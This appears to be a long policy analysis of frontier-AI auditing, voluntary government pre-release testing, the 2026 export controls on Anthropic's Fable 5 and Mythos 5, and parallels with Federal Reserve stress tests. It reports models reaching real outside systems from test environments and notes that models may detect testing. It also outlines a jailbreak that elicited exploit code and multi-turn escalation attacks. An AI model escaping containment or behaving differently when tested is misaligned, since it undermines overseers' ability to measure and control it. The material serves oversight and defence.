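The auditors start a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. The board committees are due to meet by the standards deadline, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so the first board reviews will probably rely on what management and the internal team tell the directors. None of the six companies seems to have named its auditor in the first days after the meeting.

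The 2011 US guidance on model risk at banks called for an inventory of every model, with restrictions on its use, exceptions to policy, and the dates of completed and planned validations. A board committee could ask for the same list for its company's AI models, plus every open finding and every case in which an executive overruled a validator. It should also hear from the head of validation without the chief executive in the room. These steps will do little at a company where the founder controls most of the votes and can replace the directors.

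### Choosing an external auditor

A company looking for an auditor has no obvious profession to turn to. An accounting firm can check whether staff followed a procedure, as Anthropic's annual outside reviewer already does, but it may not know whether a hacking test was good. A specialist evaluation group can judge the test but may have little experience of auditing a large company. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers both. A company that hires only one should be clear about whether it is leaving its procedures or its tests unchecked.

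On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that start to define the AI auditing profession in California. Under SB 813, a state agency will oversee "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, and will set requirements for their expertise, their methods and their independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The scheme is voluntary. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

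A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 described the verification organisations as, in effect, "super-auditors" that, unlike ordinary registered auditors, would be able to judge whether a system went beyond minimum compliance. AI safety groups supported that version, and technology trade associations opposed it.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, one day after the Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor, so the six companies will have to choose auditors before California can approve any. Their contracts could require the auditor to seek state approval once the process opens, and allow the company to replace an auditor that fails to get it.

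The Accord doesn't specify who pays the auditors. In practice each company will pay its own, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the client. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American stock market rules have dealt with the same problem in financial audits by having a committee of the board, not management, appoint the auditor and set the fee. The Accord's board committee could do this too. A fixed term of several years would also help, because management couldn't drop the auditor after one unfavorable report. So would a ban on the auditor selling the company other services.

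The contract should also specify what the auditor may see. The 2011 guidance recommended a written scope of work and a designated person inside the bank who could understand and evaluate the outside experts' results. An AI auditor needs at least the access that internal validators have. The hardest material to share is what the government has told the company about a covered model, because an auditor without a security clearance can't read a classified assessment. The company could hire some auditors with clearances, or the auditor could state in the report that it had not seen the federal findings.

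Publishing a full audit report might reveal to attackers which filter is weak, and a company could use that risk as a reason to publish nothing. The auditor could instead publish its conclusion, the scope of its work, what the company refused to show it and how many serious findings remained open, and give the technical details only to the board. The company should be allowed to correct facts and remove dangerous details, but not to change the conclusion. The auditor should also be free to announce that it has resigned.

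The Accord imposes no penalty on a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor, though other laws might. For example, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could choose to bring a deception claim against a company that falsely tells the public it has an independent audit.

### Companies that set standards together

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to "pace" development. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for pacing the development of new models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported him, according to Hindustan Times'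 *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Antitrust law mainly restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell or how they compete. An agreement on how to record a test, or on what an auditor should be able to see, is fairly easy to defend because each company can still release what it likes. An agreement to wait sixty days after a test would look much more like the conduct in the lawsuits. Shared thresholds fall in between, since they may decide whether a product reaches the market.

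Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting. His commission enforces antitrust law, so a federal case over the standards meetings seems unlikely for now, but private plaintiffs or a later administration could still sue. Companies can lower the risk by having an outside body draft the standards, keeping minutes, and leaving launch dates out of the discussion. Sharing an auditor also carries a risk, because an auditor who works for two rivals knows both their schedules.

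### Self-policing or statute

The administration believes the companies can be trusted with this. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that President Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The argument for this view is respectable, since the companies know more about their models than Congress does, testing methods go out of date within months, and a statute naming a particular test would be a nuisance within a year. The six signatories went from signing to deadlines in about two months. The Accord also leaves open turning the measures into law "over time".

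Voluntary disclosures offer some support. OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and Anthropic published the breaches of its own policy in 2024, though no federal statute required either company to do so.

Critics can point to the same companies. Anthropic loosened its main commitment in February 2026, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Crowell & Moring notes that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023. Three years later, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were disclosing tests in which models had reached outside systems. The commitments may have prevented worse incidents, and a law might not have prevented these, but the commitments are poor evidence that promises are enough.

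The Accord also covers only those who signed. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the federal centre, is not among the six.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says California acted because Washington was "unable or unwilling". MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Newsom called for sustained action "from every level of government". Illinois has gone further than California by requiring safety audits. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

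The better argument for a statute is about competition. A company that pays for a slow, thorough audit loses time to a rival that hires a friendly auditor, and a voluntary scheme can't stop the rival from doing so. A law would bind both companies. It would also ease the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on the rule with each other.

Such a law could require each frontier developer's board to appoint an auditor, guarantee the auditor's access, punish false statements to the auditor, and make the auditor's conclusion public. It wouldn't need to name any test, because the methods could stay in guidance that NIST revises as needed. This division seems more sensible than either pure self-policing or a statute full of technical thresholds, but it depends on having enough competent auditors, and at the end of 2026 there probably aren't enough.

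The bank guidance shows the risk of relying on agencies alone. Regulators kept SR 11-7 for fifteen years, then replaced it in a day with a text that examiners will not enforce. Until a statute exists, a company that wants its own checks to last can write them into contracts, with a multi-year audit term and a duty to tell the public if it ends the audit early.

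## Timing government access and making the release decision

Findings from validators, auditors and federal testers can affect a release only if they arrive while the company still has time to act on them. A company that wants to offer a model for government review should therefore plan backwards from the launch date. Executive Order 14409 sets only one interval, which is that the government may have access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", so the company has to estimate the rest of the schedule.

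### Counting back from launch

In a hypothetical schedule, a company wants to release a model to everyone on 16 June 2027 and to its trusted partners two weeks earlier, on 2 June. The government needs the model on 3 May to have the full 30 days before the partners get it.

| Date in 2027 | Step | What the company must have finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Starts screening the model during training | Threat profiles, written thresholds, a sealed test environment |
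| 12 April | Asks the government whether the model is covered | First cyber scores, compared with its own proxy for the federal threshold |
| 16 April | Freezes the version it means to release | Training |
| 30 April | Receives the internal validators' report | Capability and safeguard tests on the frozen version |
| 3 May | Hands the model to the government | Handover package and signed terms |
| 24 May | Starts any last fix for the partners' version | Review of federal findings so far |
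| 2 June | Gives the model to trusted partners | First signed release decision, agreed list of partners |
| 16 June | Releases the model to everyone | Second signed decision, based partly on what the partners found |

If the company had counted 30 days back from the public launch, it would have handed the model over on 17 May, only 16 days before the partners were due to get it. It would then have had to shorten somebody's access or postpone a launch that customers were expecting.

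The company has to make an earlier release decision in March, because staff often start using a new model before training ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it.

The schedule allows three weeks for a government determination, but this is a guess, since the order sets no deadline. If the answer is no, the company doesn't need the 30 days and can launch earlier. If no answer has come by 3 May, the company should offer the model for testing anyway, so that a slow reply doesn't delay the launch.

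The schedule would have been very different under the draft order that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump cancelled the ceremony, and *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told journalists the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Under a 90-day rule, the company in the example would have handed over its model on 4 March, with six weeks of training left, and the government would have tested a model quite different from the final one. Under a 14-day rule, the handover would have been on 19 May, and neither side would have had much time to act on a serious finding.

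### The handover package

By 3 May the company should have these things ready:

- An identifier for every version it hands over, including the release candidate, the reduced-safeguard version and the company's previous model. Testers can check their set-up by running it on the previous model, whose scores the company already knows.
- Test records that let somebody else repeat the tests, with transcripts, excluded runs and the validators' report. The company could ask federal testers to open its results only after they have recorded their own.
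- A list of known weaknesses, such as jailbreaks that still work and skills for which elicitation probably fell short.
- Signed terms on security and confidentiality.
- The name of the person who will make the release decision, a deputy, and the technical staff who can answer testers' questions.

The terms will probably take longest to settle. The order, as published in the Federal Register, lists the subjects they must cover but leaves the content open. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the terms carefully before opting in. A company should at least agree with the government on who can log in, when the government deletes its copies, and whether agencies can use the findings for any other purpose. It also has to decide where the model will run. If the model stays on the company's computers, the company keeps control of the weights, but testers can't use classified tasks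 there.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists sharing models with foreign governments among the points that the unpublished framework leaves unclear. A company that also works with foreign testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, should get written clarification on this before it signs.

The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It also warns that collecting such details in federal systems makes those systems a target for attackers. The company should decide beforehand which questions it will answer and who can approve an exception.

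Records need dates as well as version numbers. Six days after GPT-6 Astra launched, the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already listed a clarification of which alignment tests the company had built after training. A validator comparing a federal result with a company's result needs to know about such changes.

### When the model changes after the test

Developers often change a model until the day of launch. The order has no rule for a model that changes after the government has tested it, so the company should write its own rule and show it to the testers before testing starts.

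A new filter doesn't alter the model's underlying ability, so the company needs to repeat only the safeguard tests. New weights might alter it, even if the company only meant to teach the model to refuse more requests, so the company should run the same cyber tasks on both versions. In the earlier example with 200 tasks and five attempts at each, the interval for benchmark accuracy extended about 1.9 points either side of the score. The interval for the difference between two versions extends about 2.7 points either side, so three points is about the smallest rise that a test of that size can support as a trigger for a new handover.

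Suppose the company's red team finds a universal jailbreak on 20 May. If the company can block it with a new filter and retest within a week, the government has six days left to try the new filter, and the partners get the model on time. But if the company retrains the model and its cyber score rises by five points, the government's tests don't cover the new version. The company can then give the government the new version and delay the launch by up to a month, or release the old version with stricter filters.

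A company can keep training a copy of the model without having to repeat the tests. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August 2026, six days before it released the current version.

### What the government sends back

The agencies choose what to share, so public accounts are the best guide to what a company might hear, and those accounts vary widely. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the government asked for no changes after the review of Astra. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the first customers for GPT-5.6. Anthropic received a legal order with only verbal evidence to support it. None of these responses is an approval, and a company shouldn't record the lack of a response as one.

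The internal framework should include a procedure for handling disagreements with federal testers, which are likely. If the testers get past safeguards that the company thought were sound, the company should first check that the two tests were comparable. If they were, each side should try to reproduce the other's result. Where the federal tasks are classified, the company can ask for an unclassified substitute or send an employee with a clearance. Until the two sides find the cause of the disagreement, the company should act on the more worrying result.

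If the federal team attacked the model more skilfully than the company did, the company should adopt its techniques. If the company still thinks the government is wrong, the decision-maker should write down why and show the explanation to the board. Anthropic promised in the summer to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to assign staff to work beside the testers, and to share new safeguards for retesting. None of these promises covers what happens if the company and the government continue to disagree.

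### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had such a disagreement in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

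Three days after the release, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* examined it.

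The letter didn't specify the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing new.

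Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway. With the government's help, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision to lift them on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

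Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to call the flaw minor. But others can easily repeat its comparison with weaker models, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it. Anthropic measured what the jailbreak added to existing tools, while officials may have cared more that the safeguards of a new and very capable model had failed at all.

To make such arguments easier to settle, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the system. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because the technique amounted to asking the model to read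 some code and fix the flaws. With a shared scale, officials and the company would have seen where they differed, but they would still have had to agree on which criterion mattered most.

### GPT-5.6 and Astra

On 26 June, the day some organisations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in a limited preview. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and officials had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners and share their names. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the government also wanted to approve customers case by case, and the national security concerns came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office.

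OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company accepted the request as the fastest way to a wider release. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, partly because the process keeps new tools from people who defend computer networks. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below OpenAI's Critical threshold. It had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack without human help.

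Axios reported that CAISI did more testing during the preview and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Trusted partners had the model while federal testers were still evaluating it, whereas the order gives the government access first. The agencies had not yet finished the framework.

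OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about a month after the framework was complete. Chief executive Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He stressed that the review was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it". In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) reported that Brockman called the review the company's "standard testing process" with the government but wouldn't describe it, for fear of misstating the details.

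OpenAI has not said how long the review took. It released Astra 27 days after its August warning about the model's cyber abilities, so a full 30-day review would have had to start before the warning. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI first released Astra to selected business customers, including some in its cyber-defence programme, and blocked the model's most advanced cyber abilities even for them.

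### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The White House says companies need no permission to release a model. When Axios reported the green light for GPT-5.6, an official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. The order's own terms rule out a mandatory licence. The Next Web applies the same reasoning to Astra, arguing that nobody withheld approval because there was none to give. Other evidence that critics tend to overlook also supports this position. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, so the export controls were not a penalty for refusing a review. The controls also rested on a separate legal power, which the government would have had without the order. The delay to Astra that OpenAI announced in August resulted from the company's own safety rules.

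Critics focus on the administration's actions rather than the order's text. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because it sets the standard, decides who gets early access and influences when everyone else does. Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department's directive took a leading developer's best models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted what Altman called a "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). But few companies would refuse a request from officials who had just taken a competitor's models off the market.

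The same think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the president using such a power in secret and without review. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic, which has good reason to resent the controls, also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien on the day of the signing that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

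The critics' account of June and July is more accurate than the White House's. A company could legally decline to submit a model, but it could hardly expect to release a leading cyber model against the government's wishes. Later evidence slightly favours the White House, because OpenAI reports that officials asked for no changes to Astra. But that is only one release, and outsiders can't tell whether officials made undisclosed requests. The September Accord didn't settle the matter. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* criticises it for leaving companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government can intervene.

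If the process is really voluntary, a company can treat a federal test as a second opinion. It should adopt federal methods that find more problems than its own, keep its own thresholds, and submit only the models that come close to those thresholds. It can release a model despite an unresolved federal objection if its decision-maker has good reasons and signs a statement of them.

If the process is licensing in practice, the company has to predict how officials will react, and the events of June suggest that copying their tests as exactly as possible wouldn't be enough. The government had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but a report from another company's researchers still led to the controls. GPT-5.6 Sol had been through OpenAI's tests and was below its highest threshold, but officials still asked for a restricted launch. More exact copies of federal capability tests probably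 wouldn't have changed either outcome.

Other preparations would have helped more. A company can keep weaker models ready so that it can check within hours whether a reported jailbreak adds anything beyond what those models can do. It can write a staged launch into its customer contracts. It can also build a way to restrict access by country or type of customer, so that an order aimed at some users doesn't force it to cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to consider whether they need controls that identify users' nationality. Such controls would intrude on customers' privacy, but they might have let Anthropic keep its American customers. For a model near the top of the field in hacking, a company should plan on the licensing reading, since it loses little if the government turns out to be lenient.

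Semafor pointed out that developers that missed the August briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, and Nolan (2026) reported critics' fear that the secrecy lets Washington decide who gets a head start. Staying out may also be risky, because Ropes & Gray expects a voluntary scheme with many participants to become a standard of care. Semafor also reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, so a smaller developer can prepare by seeking a testing agreement with CAISI, which has made the general terms of its agreements public, and by asking CAISI how to request a determination.

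## What copying federal tests does to the quality of internal evaluation

A company that adopts federal test methods will probably improve its own tests. But those tests will also tend to fail where the government's fail, so the government's tests become a weaker check on them.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. A federal test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and a company's own test misses it 30% of the time. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, both miss the ability in 6% of cases (0.3 × 0.2). The company then adopts federal methods and cuts its miss rate to 20%. Because the two tests now use similar tasks and tools, they are more likely to miss the ability in the same models. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss it in 12% of cases (0.2 × 0.2, plus 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), twice as often as before, even though the company's own test has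 improved. Copying would have lowered this combined miss rate only if the correlation had been below one eighth.

Copying federal tests is simply an improvement for a developer whose model no federal tester will see, because only the developer's own miss rate matters. Most developers are in that position, since the federal centre had announced testing agreements with only five by May 2026. Those five have more reason to keep some tests of their own.

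### Comparable results, expertise and records

Companies' safety results used to be hard to compare. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. A common federal method helps, and NAAIMES, the international network of government testing institutes, has built its own guidance on it. Two teams that follow the same steps can at least see where they differ, if each gives enough detail for readers to understand and trust its results, as ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends.

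Companies also want the government's expertise about weapons, but a company that only copies federal documents can learn just what the agencies are willing to publish. For its nuclear filter, Anthropic learned things from the Energy Department's laboratories that no published guide would have supplied.

A second measurement is also useful because it involves cooperation with outside testers. When American and British government testers attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's products in 2025, they found flaws that the developers had missed, partly because they had different skills and tried different approaches. This is a good reason to let the government test a model, but a weak reason to copy its tests.

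The case for copying federal record-keeping is stronger. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs this summer and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A company that keeps no records of its runs can't do such a review. Keeping detailed records takes staff time and storage, but it doesn't make two tests fail in the same way.

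### The Federal Reserve's secret models

Large American banks have run their own version of a government test for more than a decade. Each year the Federal Reserve describes a hypothetical recession, and the Fed and the banks use their own models to estimate how much each bank would lose in it. The Fed's estimate affects how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) a bank must hold.

The Fed long withheld the full details of its stress test models for two reasons that also apply to AI. The first was that banks could game the tests. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes a warning that banks would "take risks in areas not well-captured by the stress test" to reduce their estimated losses. The second was the risk of a "model monoculture". If every bank copied the Fed's model, banks might stop developing models suited to their own business, and all of them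 could miss the same new risk.

Secrecy can also discourage socially useful investments. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which banks game the test if they know how it works, but may avoid such investments for fear of failing if they don't. The regulator can solve the second problem by making the test easier. Some disclosure may still be better, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk.

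AI developers face a version of the second problem. After the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the company added a filter that also increased the number of harmless coding requests blocked. A developer that doesn't know what officials will object to has a reason to block too much.

### Whether the banks copied the Fed

Because the Fed and the banks both publish their projections, economists could check for copying. *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares the projections for the 18 largest banks in 2013, 2014 and 2015. In 2015 the Fed projected a combined loss of about $200 billion and the banks projected about $160 billion, a smaller gap than in 2013.

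Within that total, the revenue projections had moved closer together, but the gap in loan-loss projections was about as wide in 2015 as in 2013. The loan-loss gap did shrink between 2014 and 2015, but mainly because the Fed lowered its own projection, so a closing gap does not prove that the banks are copying.

The follow-up, Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (2015), looked at banks one by one. If a bank were copying, its estimates should resemble the Fed's from the year before. Instead, banks' estimates followed their own earlier ones, and the Fed's earlier estimates made no statistically significant difference. Banks did move to close the previous year's gap with the Fed to some extent on revenue, but not on loan losses or net income. When the Fed had projected higher loan losses than a bank, the bank lowered its own projection the next year almost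 half the time.

Three years is a short record, but there was no sign of copying later either. In 2024 the gap between the Fed's capital projections and those of nine large banks was the widest in at least six years, according to *US banks’ stress test accuracy worsens in DFAST 2024*.

This evidence shows that firms don't converge on a model they have to guess at, which is reassuring about monoculture. But the banks couldn't see the Fed's full models, so it doesn't show whether firms would converge on a published one.

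Banks may have responded to stress tests by changing their lending rather than their models. Bräuning and Fillat (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, found from loan-level data that the largest American banks' portfolios had grown more alike since stress testing began in 2012. They attribute this to the tests, because banks cut back on the loans that lose most in the Fed's scenarios. They also found that the banks' contributions to systemic risk rose. In Europe, by contrast, Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025), in *Gaming the Test?*, found that banks' portfolios became less alike around the time of the EU-wide test. The two studies cover different banks and periods, so both could be right.

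### The Fed's decision to publish

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models. According to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025), the documentation would generally include each model's equations, variables, coefficients, limitations and alternatives. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of "limited transparency" and the lack of a meaningful appeals process, while others worried that banks would "game the result", as American Banker reported. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze banks' stress-related capital requirements until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments.

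The Fed's board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the changes together to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Governor Michael Barr voted against the rules, saying the test would lose credibility and would no longer be an effective way to judge whether the largest banks had enough capital (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). It is too early to know whether he is right, since no bank has yet gone through a full cycle under the new rules.

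Before the 2008 financial crisis, a federal office called OFHEO ran a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) write in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* that the test was "fully disclosed" and "failed spectacularly". A later version of their work, *The failure of supervisory stress testing*, identifies two main problems: OFHEO never updated the part of the model that predicted how mortgages would perform, and its scenario for falling house prices was too mild.

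Disclosure may have contributed to the first problem. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* quotes a suggestion by Frame et al. that OFHEO may have left the model unchanged partly because the law required it to publish the model in full. If so, an agency that publishes its method also needs an easy way to change it. This is a warning for companies that copy AI 800-1, whose second draft was almost two years old in December 2026.

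### How far the bank comparison carries over

A developer would like a low danger score, much as a bank would like a low loss estimate. Each produces its own figure alongside the government's, and the government's counts for more.

A bank that learns the Fed's formula still has to sell loans or raise capital to change its result, but a hacking task loses most of its value once the solution gets into a model's training data. The Fed's decision to publish is therefore a precedent for publishing how the government scores models, and perhaps what counts as a covered frontier model, but not for publishing the tasks.

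A banking crisis usually involves many banks failing together, which is why similar portfolios worry regulators, but a single dangerous AI model can cause serious harm on its own. Unlike a bank's loans, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested.

### Training towards the test

A developer can fit its model to a test without meaning to. If the team runs its copy of a federal test every week and keeps the changes that improve the result, the model gradually gets better at that test. A filter that blocks the kinds of attack in the federal guidance may then score well and still let other attacks through.

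A coalition told NIST in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimisation. Similarly, Barbieri and colleagues found signs that European banks improve their capital ratios for show before a stress test, especially the banks that go on to score badly.

Keeping federal tasks secret limits the damage, since a developer can't train on a test it hasn't seen. It can still fit its model to its own copy of the test, which will inflate the model's score on that copy. A federal test would reveal this, because the internal results would keep improving while the federal ones didn't. A developer with no federal test coming can detect the same problem with its own held-out tasks, if it uses them only once, near the end of training.

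### Dangers outside the federal list

The federal testing centre concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the classified benchmark covers only cyber. If a company with a fixed testing budget copies these priorities, it will spend less on testing for other risks.

The National Fair Housing Alliance gave NIST an example in which it tested several language models that recommended homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for "steering", which means directing people to particular neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure, and that even a well-run evaluation can miss the harms that matter most. None of the federal danger tests would measure steering. The example shows a gap in the guidance, but not that any company has dropped a test because of it, which would be harder to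 establish.

The remedy is to write the list of risks before opening the federal documents, then use federal methods where they fit.

### Single prompts and longer conversations

Much of what the government publishes about running tests concerns automated benchmarks, many of which ask the model one question at a time. In November, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explained why that isn't enough to judge safety. The paper concerns a model's behaviour rather than its abilities, and covers both people who ask for harmful things and people who could be harmed by accident, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug.

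Anthropic's main objection to testing with single prompts is that people usually get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as saying that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks harmless on its own.

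Longer conversations are more likely to contain a harmful reply, even when nobody escalates. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, a conversation of five replies has almost a 10% chance of containing at least one. Real attackers do escalate. In Conley and Chang's tests of 15 leading models for Cisco, attack success rates ranged from 2% to 65% with single prompts and from 8% to 88% over several turns, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

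Anthropic uses a second AI model to play the user and react to each answer, and fails the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point. Anthropic also objects to scoring models by how often they refuse, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well without helping people in a crisis.

These tests also have weaknesses. A simulated user may not behave like a real scammer, and each run is different, so comparing two models takes more runs. Another AI model usually marks the answers, and it may call an answer safe because it includes a warning, or favour long answers and models from its own developer. Anthropic recommends checking these markers against human experts. The housing alliance needed a manual audit to find invented answers and faulty prompts that its automated scoring had missed.

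Federal testers also go beyond single prompts. In 2025 they spent months attacking whole products. A company that copies only AI 800-2 would therefore have much of the federal method for measuring ability but very little of what the government's red teams do.

### Blind spots that every company shares

One mistake in a shared test can already affect several companies. This summer OpenAI and Anthropic separately disclosed that models had reached real systems from test environments run by outside suppliers. SC Media reports that one supplier, Irregular, later said its customers' disclosures all came from the same fault in one test scenario. That was a containment failure, but a scoring error in a widely used test would spread the same way.

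Whether using different tests is safer than using the same one depends on what developers tell one another about their results. Suppose five developers' models all have the same dangerous ability, and each developer's test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, there is a 67% chance that at least one developer misses the ability, but only a 0.03% chance that all five do. If all five use the same test and get the same result, both chances are 20%.

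An attacker needs only one developer to have missed a problem, so a common test is safer than separate tests if the companies keep their findings to themselves. If the first developer to find the problem warns the others, separate tests are far safer, because somebody will almost certainly find it. Companies that want the benefit of different tests therefore need a quick way to share results, such as the near-miss reporting that the federal incident practices recommend. They could also share a small set of tasks for comparison and each write the rest.

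### A minimum that becomes the most anyone does

Once a federal standard exists, a manager who is short of time can ask why the company should do more than the standard requires. Banks seem to have behaved this way. Gallardo (2016) observed that as stress test results stabilised, some institutions managed their capital more and more tightly and began to manage it to the Fed's projected results. The whole system then depended more on the Fed's models. According to American Banker, an earlier paper from the Treasury's research office made the related point that results become less informative as they become more predictable.

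Some of this is ordinary compliance. A bank that holds exactly the required capital is obeying the rule, and if that proves too little, the regulator set the requirement too low. A federal minimum for AI would also require large improvements from the weakest developers, such as one whose new model is vulnerable to a jailbreak already published for its previous model.

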